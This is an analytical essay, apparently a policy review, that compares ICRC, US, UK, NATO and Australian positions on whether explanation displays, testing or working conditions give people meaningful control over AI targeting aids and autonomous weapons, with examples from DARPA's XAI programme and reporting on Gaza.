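*Cancelling or suspending.* Suppose the commander approves the strike for 10:30, and at 09:40 a bus brings children to the school. The display still shows the same three reasons, and all of them are true. Unless the display updates and someone is watching it, no one will learn from it that the legal position has changed. The ICRC requires timely information up to the launch of the attack and, as far as feasible, during it. It does not accept instructions given in advance as sufficient on their own. Someone has to keep watching the school after the approval and needs a quick way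 to reach whoever can stop the strike.

A better display would help with all four duties. It could give the age of each item, mark what nobody has checked, and show recent civilian movement. People would still have to find what is missing and decide whether the harm is excessive.

### Why autonomous weapons also need limits

Now suppose the commander releases an autonomous weapon to search the whole town for command posts over six hours. An engineer explains clearly that it will attack any building with two or more antennas and at least three military vehicles outside. This helps the commander see that the school might match. But thirty other buildings might also match, and each has different occupants and hours of use.

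The ICRC argues that, because the user does not choose the particular target, the commander must make sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. No commander can do that for thirty buildings over six hours. An explanation display shows the commander what might trigger a strike but does not reduce the number of situations to assess. The ICRC would reduce that number by restricting the area, the duration, the number of engagements and the kinds of target, and by allowing use only where civilians are absent. It also wants users to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, as far as feasible.

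The ICRC's strictest limit is on targets. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, because their legal status is less likely to change between activation and strike. The December draft in Geneva contained this restriction, but it was gone by July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore it, giving the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could never attack the school, however well someone could explain its reasons.

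The ICRC does not ask for the same limits on targeting aids, because a person still selects the specific target and time of attack. But its submission does call for some comparable limits, such as using an aid only for tasks and settings in which armed forces have rigorously tested it, and suspending it when problems appear. It also recommends "tactical patience", which may mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation.

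The number of targets also matters for decision aids, because each target recommendation needs its own inquiries. The US Army's hopes for Maven imply 72 seconds per decision, which is too short for a second radio bearing and a new drone pass. The ICRC sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of targets per reviewer. An army could adopt all 16 of the ICRC's recommendations, claim to have considered tactical patience, and still make a decision every 72 seconds.

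### The comparison with a human analyst

Commanders have always relied on intelligence analysts, though they cannot inspect an analyst's brain. If the law lets them act on an analyst's report, it may seem odd to require them to understand software better than they understand the analyst.

None of the duties in the table requires a commander to understand how an analyst thinks. The commander has to do what is feasible to verify the target, using all sources reasonably available. When an analyst reports a command post in a school, the commander has to ask what the analyst saw, when and how they saw it, how sure they are, and what else might explain it. An experienced analyst may recognise a headquarters at a glance and struggle to say how. The commander can still use the report as a reason to look further, and can attack if the other evidence is strong enough.

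By the same standard, a commander could lawfully approve a target that an unexplainable model first suggested, if independent evidence established the military use and someone properly assessed the harm. A fully explained recommendation could still fail the standard if nobody had looked for civilians. The ICRC asks that users understand algorithms and the weighting of datasets, which is more than the law requires them to know about a human analyst. This request is defensible as design advice but hard to present as an existing legal duty.

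There are good reasons for the advice. A commander can send an analyst back to find out whether the school is a shelter, and the analyst can answer for a careless report. Software cannot share the blame, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* stresses that humans remain legally responsible. A commander also might not suspect that a model is out of date. The ICRC notes that training data can quickly lose its value once a conflict begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. An analyst may hear that the enemy has started putting decoy antennas on schools, while a model trained before the war may go on scoring those schools as command posts.

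The commander needs to know when a source, human or machine, is likely to be wrong. For the school, the age and origin of the evidence and a warning about decoys would be more useful than an account of the model's internal calculations. When other sources are available, one analyst's unsupported report is not enough to justify attacking a school, and in the ICRC's view, a targeting aid's recommendation alone is not enough either.

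## The defence ministries' view: understandable systems support human judgement

Defence ministries agree with the ICRC that a person must make the final judgement and answer for it, but they expect more from the equipment. Their policy papers present understandable systems as part of what makes good judgement possible, and they include understanding in the rules for designing and buying AI.

This argument is strongest when a targeting aid is usually right. Suppose testing shows that nine in ten of its recommendations are correct. The reviewer then knows how far to trust the aid on average, but not which recommendations are wrong. An explanation display might help identify them. If the heat map for a supposed missile launcher highlights the tube behind the cab, the reviewer has some reason to accept the label, but if it highlights a shadow on the road, the reviewer has good reason to doubt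 the label, even though the confidence score is 87 per cent in both cases.

Put fully, the argument has four steps:

1. The display shows the reasons for the recommendation.
2. The reviewer understands those reasons in the time available.
3. The reviewer's trust comes to match the system's accuracy in the case at hand, so they accept sound recommendations and reject wrong ones.
4. The decision to attack therefore remains the reviewer's own judgement.

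Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The display may show reasons that had little to do with the output. An officer with 72 seconds may misread accurate reasons, and one who reads them correctly may still defer to the machine. A reviewer may correctly accept that the truck is a launcher without checking who is standing beside it.

Suppose a targeting aid makes 100 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. The display exposes the flaw in eight of the ten, and the reviewer notices six of those flaws and rejects five of the six recommendations. Each step works at least three-quarters of the time, but together they catch only half the errors. This would still be a large improvement if the same reviewer would have caught two errors without the display. It would justify calling the display helpful, but not claiming that it secures human control.

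### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on the first three steps in its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to let people understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. Achieving appropriate trust is a more demanding goal than simply raising trust.

Eleven research teams built systems for two kinds of problem. In one, an analyst had to decide which of a system's findings in large collections of images, video and text deserved attention, a task that resembles vetting nominated targets. In the other, an operator had to work with an autonomous system, such as a simulated robot or vehicle. A separate team of psychologists said an explanation should improve these users' mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works and when it fails. A better mental model should then improve their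 performance on the task and lead them to rely on the system when they should.

David Gunning and Matt Turek, who managed the programme, and two colleagues reviewed the results in a 2021 retrospective. The teams' user studies had involved about 12,700 people, some 10,800 of whom took part online without supervision. Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases.

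That last finding is the most encouraging for the ministries, because a targeting reviewer most needs help when the recommendation is wrong. But the studies covered tasks as different as answering questions about photographs and judging how a program plays a strategy game, so they don't provide a single error-catching rate that an army could apply to strike approvals. Most participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. The preference for explanations is weak evidence for the ministries' argument, since people can like an explanation that misleads them.

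The managers concluded that no solution was universal. They compared an AI system to a doctor, who has to explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They thought that automatically fitting explanations to each kind of user was still far off. They also wanted better measures of whether an explanation works, and more help from psychologists in developing them. Language models have since made it easy to reword an explanation for any reader, but a measure of whether explanations improve readers' decisions is still needed.

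### What the US directive requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", so that operators can make informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets. The first version, from 2012, already contained this phrase, well before DARPA's programme began.

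An interface can meet the directive's requirement without explaining the system's choices, although a quick reading may suggest otherwise. The directive's example of an understandable interface is one that makes clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could do all of this by showing a crew that the radar works, the missile is ready and the crew must act next, without showing why the software picked a particular vehicle.

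Another clause does mention explanation, calling for a system's technology and data to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The odd phrase "explainable by" implies that these personnel give the explanation, and they might be engineers who never see a live target. The directive does not define "relevant personnel", so the clause does not entitle the operator to an explanation.

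The directive also incorporates the department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Despite its name, the principle is mostly about explainability in a general sense, because it requires people to understand the system but does not require that anyone be able to reconstruct a particular strike.

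Operators and commanders get most of their understanding from training. The armed services must train them to understand a system's functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The services must also certify that operators have had the training needed to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. The American delegation in Geneva objected to an abstract requirement to understand the weapon, but the directive itself requires a good deal of understanding, tied to particular jobs and systems.

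Shortly before an autonomous weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that its capabilities, interfaces, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement. This is the closest thing the directive has to a test of human judgement. The department could demonstrate this by giving operators a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and counting how many wrong ones they reject, but the directive does not require this or set a pass mark. The minimum thresholds of risk and reliability it provides for apply to the performance of the autonomy, so a weapon whose operators caught only three in ten wrong targets would not breach any numerical limit in the directive.

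### Whether the directive covers targeting aids

The directive covers only weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes those that use autonomy to identify possible targets, alert an operator to them and prioritise them, which is what a targeting aid does. An aid that comes as part of a missile battery therefore seems to fall under the directive. It is much less clear whether the directive covers software such as Maven, which serves a headquarters and sends targets to many different weapons.

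CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as being about drones and munitions, although the software that commands them increasingly makes the important choices. It proposes defining autonomous weapons to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close a gap, but an aid that waits for a person's approval would still be semi-autonomous at most. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, which includes the check on whether interfaces and training allow human judgement, though the general requirements on interfaces, testing and training would still apply. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need.

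On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It also calls for testing and a training curriculum, and holds commanders accountable. It does not mention explainability, and it neither prevents nor requires the removal of "explainable by relevant personnel" from the new directive.

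The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego asked the department that month how the new version would prevent friendly fire, naming targeting recommendations alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as possible causes (Gallego 2026). He treats a recommendation as dangerous in itself, even when a person decides whether to act on it. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published an update by early December, which leaves the 2023 text in force.

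### Britain, NATO and Australia

British policy comes closer than the American directive to requiring that people understand a particular result. In its 2022 statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence made "understanding" one of five principles for military AI. Relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems *and their outputs*, and designers must build in ways to make this possible. A recommended target is an output, so the principle can be read as supporting an explanation display.

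The statement also accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. For those, it requires only that the ministry be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people formally responsible for the system. An audit of outputs can establish that a model labels launchers correctly 95 per cent of the time without revealing how. That might reasonably satisfy the responsible official, but an officer reviewing one truck would learn nothing about that truck from it.

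The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turned the principles into a directive. In 2025 the ministry still described it as the principal policy framework for safe and responsible AI. A set of training cards, which the ministry's research laboratory Dstl helped to produce, shows how project teams are supposed to apply it. One card, *The UK's AI Principles*, lists developers, operators, decision-makers and other stakeholders as needing sufficient understanding of a system and its outputs. Another, *Principles into Practice*, explains that JSP 936 emphasises transparency and explainability so that operators can "comprehend and predict system actions". It adds that JSP 936 requires suitably qualified and experienced staff. A second card with the same title calls for full technical documentation, including the model's architecture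 and the history of its data.

These cards are meant to start discussions and do not replace a formal risk assessment. Their list of audiences is useful, but each project decides what counts as "sufficient". According to the card *Supporting Resources*, the toolkit for assessing ethical risks, Part 2 of JSP 936, is not available to the general public, so outsiders can't check whether it sets a threshold for what an operator must understand or how many errors they must catch.

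NATO made "explainability and traceability" one of the six principles in its 2021 AI strategy and kept the principles when it revised the strategy in 2024. Under this principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures, and through verification and validation by NATO or its members. The principle does not specify who must be able to understand an application, and the procedures it lists are more useful to a test engineer or an auditor than to an officer approving a strike. It also contains no measure of understanding, although NATO's review board for data and AI began work in 2023 on a certification standard that would turn the principles into checks.

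*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 technical report from Australia's defence science agency, organises its subject around responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and avoids the word "explainability" in its headings. Its question about traceability is how people record the actions of AI, which fits an investigator's needs much better than the American principle of the same name. Its question about trust, how people can trust AI, is closer to a reviewer's needs. The report offers project teams a method for working through these questions but, unlike a directive, does not bind commanders.

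### Who receives the explanation

The people who need to understand a targeting aid have different questions and ask them at different times. The provisions in the last column use general words, and a ministry could apply several of them to more than one person.

| Person | Question | When | Closest provision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | What in the data leads the model astray? | Before service and after each update | US: auditable methods and documentation; UK: model architecture and history of data |
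| Legal reviewer | Can forces use the system lawfully in the intended conditions? | Before the purchase or modification of a weapon | US: legal review, with no separate requirement for an explanation |
| Commander | When should I not rely on it? | Before an operation | US: training on capabilities and limitations; UK: understanding by decision-makers |
| Operator or reviewer | Why this target? | Before approval | UK: understanding of outputs; US: an understandable interface, mainly about status and controls |
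| Investigator | What happened, and why? | After a strike | NATO: review procedures; Australia: records of what the AI did |

The documents are least specific about explanations for the operator or reviewer, the person explanation displays are meant for. The strongest support for giving that person reasons is Britain's reference to outputs. The documents are more specific about explanations given long before the decision, in training and technical files, and about those that people could reconstruct afterwards.

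This emphasis is understandable because a ministry can inspect documentation and record who attended a course, but it is harder to specify what someone must grasp about a target they have never seen. A legal reviewer or commander can also stop a bad system before it recommends anything. But explaining the system thoroughly to the ministry's engineers and lawyers does not complete even the first of the four steps for the person approving the strike.

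### How much the documents claim for explanation

None of these policies treats explanation as enough for human judgement. The American directive comes closest by linking an understandable interface to informed decisions about targets, but it lists that interface alongside testing, training, doctrine, legal review and commanders' duties. Britain lists understanding alongside human-centricity, responsibility, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. NATO has separate principles for lawfulness, responsibility, reliability, bias and the ability to disengage a system.

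In its 2022 plan for responsible AI, the Pentagon sought to build soldiers' trust through a combination of education, training, testing, live monitoring, confidence metrics and user feedback. Only the confidence metrics are likely to appear on a reviewer's screen. The Pentagon relied on the other measures to ensure that the systems deserved that trust. CSIS gives explanation a similar supporting role. It recommends tools that trace how a model reached a decision and let the people running a mission define and measure good performance before deployment.

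A ministry can therefore accept that displays sometimes fail without abandoning its policy, because testing or a commander's intervention may catch what the reviewer misses. This is a sensible way to design any safety system, but it makes the policy difficult to disprove. The ministry can answer evidence that one safeguard failed, such as reviewers missing most wrong recommendations or tests missing a decoy, by pointing to another. To know whether the safeguards work together, it would have to measure how many errors get past all of them.

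The Pentagon's record on measurement is poor. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the 2022 plan in October 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the auditors found that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April, and that the division supporting the plan had filled only three of its ten posts in February. The department had counted completed tasks but had no metrics for its implementation of responsible AI. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) cites officials as saying that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

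The 2023 directive required the department's AI and research offices to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for its ethical principles. For a targeting aid, one such requirement could be that reviewers catch a minimum share of errors, measured with and without the display, at the speed they work in a real operation. The audit did not test explanation displays, and an unfinished plan does not prove that any reviewer approved a wrong target.

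## The view that control rests on testing and reliability, not explanation

Some defenders of military AI accept that a person must control it but deny that this person needs to know why it produces a given output. They argue that an operator controls a system by knowing how often and in which conditions it fails, and by not using it in those conditions. The United States and Israel came close to this view in Geneva when they opposed a separate requirement of explainability. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood has developed the view in most detail, first in a paper about explanation and then in one about control.

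### Who needs the explanation

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explainability mainly helps the engineers who design or troubleshoot a system. If a prototype keeps labelling fuel trucks as missile launchers, for example, an engineer who learns that it responds to any long cylinder behind a cab knows what to add to the training data. A soldier using the finished system needs to know when it will work and when it won't, which Wood thinks training can teach without turning the soldier into a programmer. A report by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, quoted in a catalogue of the Inclusive Design Research Centre, similarly found the explanation techniques of its time "useful primarily for development purposes", though it left open whether they might also help users.

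Nobody reads explanations while an autonomous weapon operates without oversight, and Wood argues that reading them before launch would help little. At that point the weapon has not encountered its targets, so an explanation could only list everything that might affect its choices, such as the angle of approach, temperature and light. The full list would be too long to use, and shortening it might leave out the factor that matters.

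Someone who can still stop an attack can make better use of an explanation, and so can a reviewer with a targeting aid. Wood worries that the explanation may mislead them. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier analyses a photograph of a dog. The heat map showing the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky is almost the same as the one showing the evidence that it is a transverse flute. A reviewer who saw only the husky map would probably take it as support for the label. A more detailed explanation might expose the problem, but only to someone with the time and technical knowledge to follow it.

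Explanations may also make armies careless. Wood expects them to assume that anyone with general training can operate a system that explains itself, and to treat explainability as a "check box" for permissible use. He offers no data, but experiments in which explanations raised people's trust make this plausible. As a historical example, he uses the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Wood argues that the ship's Aegis combat system was not opaque in principle, and blames poor cooperation between the crew, their equipment and other units. But he quotes an account that also lists a "poor human–machine interface" among the causes, so a better display might have helped, even if the crew did not need the software's reasoning explained.

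### Limits set before launch

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) turns this into an account of meaningful human control. He adopts a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood holds that people who set the rules competently can have meaningful control even if they cannot intervene afterwards.

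His main example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The person deploying it only needs to know about this confusion, not its cause, to keep the weapon away from building sites, or to use it on farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. They can also rule out some other unwanted outcomes by restricting its range, setting a shutdown time, loading a list of markings it must not strike, or requiring several sensors to agree.

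Wood's standard for control is low. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the weapon but is using it criminally. The ICRC argued that activating an opaque weapon is unlawful by comparing it to blind firing. Wood could agree about the law and still say that the shooter was in control. So even if an opaque weapon can be under human control in his sense, that doesn't show that anyone may use it, and he doesn't claim that it does.

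Wood's argument also doesn't extend easily to targeting aids. He calls decision-support systems an archetype of "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over judgements they should make themselves. Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon has to think about targets, bystanders and limits before anything happens, whereas a reviewer usually starts from the software's recommendation, which frames everything the reviewer considers. Wood accepts that good design and training can reduce this problem. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to debates that lump very different military systems together. Using Wood's defence of autonomous weapons to justify approving a targeting aid's recommendations without seeing reasons would be a mistake of that kind.

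### Dogs, drugs and people

A more general argument, which could cover targeting aids, starts from the fact that people already rely on things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. A handler can't inspect a combat dog's reasons but, after long training together, can predict what it will do and recognise situations in which it may misbehave. Wood says he can distinguish six ways in which his own dog, Buddy, sniffs, one of which means that food is near and Buddy needs to be put on the lead. Even if he described all six to a stranger, the stranger couldn't tell them apart. An animal psychologist might be better than the handler at explaining the dog's behaviour but worse at predicting it. Wood concludes that soldiers should be "handlers" of particular systems they know well.

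People are a harder case because they can give reasons. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a military lawyer who also advises the American Red Cross, uses psychological research to argue that these reasons are often wrong. In one experiment, people memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to say Tide when asked to name a laundry detergent. They said they liked the box or that their mothers used it, but never mentioned the word pair. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the picture they had rejected. They noticed the switch only 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

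Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. Petrov said that five missiles were too few for a real attack, that the detection system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", which Kovite thinks probably influenced him more than any of those reasons.

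If commanders control people whose explanations are this unreliable, control would seem not to require reliable explanations. But Kovite concludes instead that people may have overestimated how much control they had over human decisions. She hopes that AI able to explain itself will be easier to correct than a soldier. One of her cases is the American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. When a member of the gunship's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians, the soldier on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile. This only repeated the assumption that the crew member had questioned. Armies do rely on opaque human judgement, but Kunduz is evidence against relying on it more.

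### What would replace explanation

Computational reliabilism, which Durán (2025) sets out in *Beyond transparency*, provides a theory of knowledge for this view. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives true outputs most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from technical performance, sound scientific practice and scrutiny by competent communities. Scientists trust microscopes on similar grounds, including the laws of optics and the skills of the people who use them.

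Durán asks for several kinds of evidence because accuracy alone can mislead. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals, and reported about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán argues that this didn't justify judging anyone a criminal by their face. His objection is sound, but it depends on knowing what the network responded to, which is already a rough explanation. So even on the reliability view, someone has to know roughly what a system responds to, though that person could be a tester rather than the reviewer.

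Testers would try a targeting aid on scenes like those expected in war, including decoys and civilian vehicles, and record errors separately for each condition. Suppose the aid is wrong in 24 of 800 recommendations in clear weather (3 per cent) and 76 of 200 in fog (38 per cent). Overall, it is right 90 per cent of the time. A commander could forbid its use in fog without knowing why it fails there, which would avoid 76 of the 100 errors but also lose 124 correct recommendations. Operators would learn about the aid's limits in fog during training.

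The tests should include the reviewers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats the performance of people and AI working together as one indicator of reliability. If reviewers did just as well without an explanation display, they would not need one.

Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that people can exercise judgement during development, testing or fielding, and that if a weapon is safer without someone confirming each target, safety is no reason to keep that person. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, late human overrides are the least trustworthy way to fix algorithmic errors in military settings, because time is short and information is incomplete.

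Davidovic also identifies a danger in testing. Test staff might wrongly reject legitimate targets that are next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. If developers then remove the misleading information, the staff's decisions become more accurate because it is easier to agree with the machine. But if a later target is next to a real school bus, the reviewer may no longer see the detail that would have made them stop.

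### Which recommendation is wrong?

Even if the commander forbids using the system in fog, 24 of the 800 clear-weather recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who knew only the error rate could not tell which ones, and would make the fewest mistakes by approving all 800.

A similar difficulty arises in medicine when a doctor and a system disagree about a patient. Computational reliabilism suggests that the doctor should defer if the system is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the theory does not yet settle such disagreements. In targeting, deferring to the system would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify the particular target.

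Defenders could reply that testers should divide the conditions more finely, so that the reviewer gets an error rate for cases like the one under review. This helps, but it requires many more trials. If a system makes no errors in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of target make 60 combinations, and testing each to that standard would take 18,000 trials.

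A better reply is that the reviewer can look for independent evidence about the target. If a second drone pass shows the supposed launcher refuelling other vehicles, the reviewer can reject the label without knowing why the model applied it. However, this requires time and access to source data, and an explanation display can provide that access. The reply is therefore an objection to displays of the model's reasoning, but not to displays of evidence.

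A concern for reliability is also compatible with displays of reasoning. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. If a display does the same for targeting reviewers, someone who cares only about measured performance has a good reason to include it.

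### From the test range to the battlefield

Test results predict performance only in conditions that resemble the test. Some years ago, a US Air Force target-recognition system was right only about 25 per cent of the time from a new sensor angle, although its confidence was 90 per cent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An Air Force official blamed the training data. Recognition models have improved greatly since then, but an enemy can still look for conditions that nobody tested.

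Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the same objection applies to soldiers. No army can train them for every situation or safely expose them to a realistic fear of death, whereas a machine can go through far more scenarios. Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only where it can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thinks autonomous weapons may not meet that standard for close fighting in dense cities for decades, if ever.

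This is a fair answer to anyone who would hold machines to a standard that soldiers can't meet. But machine errors can spread differently. If every headquarters uses the same model, one new decoy might fool it everywhere, while a thousand analysts would be less likely to all make the same mistake. A model can also change overnight, unlike the dog in Wood's example. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* warns that changes in data and updates to a model can undermine what users know about its reliability. An army could retest each version before releasing it, but this takes time.

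*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states have a duty not to deploy AI-enabled weapons without rigorous testing. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith and test extensively, but Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* reports that developers have frequently sidelined testing or deliberately cut it short in favour of speed. A reviewer is badly placed to notice this, because they can compare a display with the image in front of them but have to take the test results on trust.

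### Questions and responsibility

Human analysts, unlike software, can answer a commander's questions and be blamed for carelessness. The experiments Kovite describes suggest that their answers may not reveal what led to their judgements. But the law doesn't require a commander to know how an analyst thinks, and an answer can help verify a target even if it misdescribes the analyst's thinking. Petrov's superiors could check whether ground radars had confirmed the launch, whether or not this had influenced him. Kovite also notes that people can identify what influenced them when it was noticeable and plausibly relevant, as a tube behind a truck's cab would be for an analyst looking for launchers.

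Wood argues that handlers are responsible for their dogs, and that those who deploy a system are responsible for where and how they use it. The Asser Institute (2024), a Dutch centre for international law, explains that opacity may still weaken accountability, because it is hard to blame people for results they could not reasonably have foreseen, and an unexplainable system's mistake might be such a result. Known error rates partly address this problem. A commander who uses an aid in fog after tests showed a 38 per cent error rate can't claim that its mistakes were unforeseeable, but a reviewer who approved one of the 24 clear-weather errors has a much better excuse.

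*Performance or Explainability?*, a legal study by Kwik and van Engers (2023) summarised by the Asser Institute, considers cases where the model that is easier to understand is also less accurate. Kwik and van Engers conclude that IHL requires a minimum of both performance and explainability, so a state can't use good test results to excuse a complete lack of explanation. Once a system meets both minimums, they argue that performance should take priority, so a state should choose the more accurate system over the one that is easier to explain.

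## The view that displays can give only the appearance of control

A group of lawyers, political scientists and philosophers, most of them working in Europe, argues that targeting aids often give reviewers no real chance to refuse a recommendation. Without that chance, it is little use for reviewers to understand a recommendation, as the defence ministries want, or for operators to know when to distrust the system, as the defenders of testing want. If the group is right, an explanation display can make an approval look considered when it was not.

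These critics object to the conditions in which people have to read explanations, not to explanation itself. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) even recommends that targeting aids present their output in a form users can interpret.

### From choosing to approving

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject armed forces' usual description of targeting aids as tools that leave the decision with a person. Drawing on reports about Gaza, they argue that the aids increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can therefore constrain legally important decisions that people are supposed to make. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think American policy has neglected these aids because of a "flawed presumption" that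 they preserve human judgement.

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) use "choice architecture" to mean the way a system filters and frames information before a person decides. In their account, operators increasingly approve the system's outputs instead of examining the intelligence themselves. The process loses friction, such as an awkward question or a wait for a second source, and they argue that this friction gives people room to verify, doubt and make legal assessments.

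Suppose the software flags a truck as a missile launcher, rating "launcher" at 48 per cent and "fuel truck" at 45, but the screen shows only the first label, with a heat map over the truck's tube. The heat map explains that label but not the alternative, so the reviewer can study it carefully and never learn that "fuel truck" scored almost as high. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap", in which the system discards the alternatives early and the commander can only approve the one option left.

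Amoroso and colleagues turn the criticism into a standard. They call it extended meaningful human control because it extends a concept developed for autonomous weapons to targeting aids. The person's most important role is to act as a fail-safe, catching errors that the machine cannot catch itself. To do this, decision-makers must be able to check whether the system's perceptions are accurate, form a considered judgement about its recommendation, evaluate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter its advice. A display can help with the first two, but the third requires information about civilians and surroundings, and the fourth requires time and authority. Without these conditions, Amoroso and colleagues see only a "procedural façade of control". Their standard sensibly covers the reviewer's working conditions as well as the display, though it sets no minimum time for a review.

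### What pressure does to a displayed reason

Suppose the display's reason for calling the truck a launcher is that it left a known missile depot at dawn. A reviewer with time can open the footage, confirm that it shows the same truck and ask what else leaves that depot, but one in a hurry can only read the reason and find it plausible.

The number of targets adds to the time pressure. Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, cite a press report that Israel's Gospel system could generate more than 100 targets a day, where the military had previously produced 50 a year. They expect long lists to encourage action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. One Israeli officer said, "Because of the system, the targets never end." Rejecting a target therefore brings no relief, because another one is waiting.

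Superiors can also discourage refusal. Another Israeli source said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Amoroso and colleagues, drawing on Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, add that an operator who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, whereas one who follows it can blame the system. A reviewer who notices a weak reason therefore has a motive to let it pass.

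Opacity affects what reviewers think to ask. A language model can turn the output of several programs into one clear paragraph, and Woodcock and Dorsey worry that this hides where the data came from and how good it was. Amoroso and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. They apply this to lists of targets, but it seems to apply equally to displayed reasons. A reviewer shown three good reasons for attacking a building may be less likely to wonder about a fact missing from the screen. Dorsey also warns that an early casualty estimate may anchor a commander's judgement, keeping it close to that figure even when new information supports a different one.

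Much of this psychological research comes from other settings. Researchers have tested automation bias experimentally in aviation, but Amoroso and colleagues describe the evidence from military decision aids as anecdotal. The best-known evidence on actual targeting reviews is testimony from Gaza.

### Testimony and denials about Gaza

The Israeli military confirms that its intelligence analysts use two tools, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") and Lavender. In an account published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that Habsora combines data and suggests physical objects that may have a military use, while Lavender is a database that links information about members of armed groups. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. The military said at the time that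 Habsora had helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

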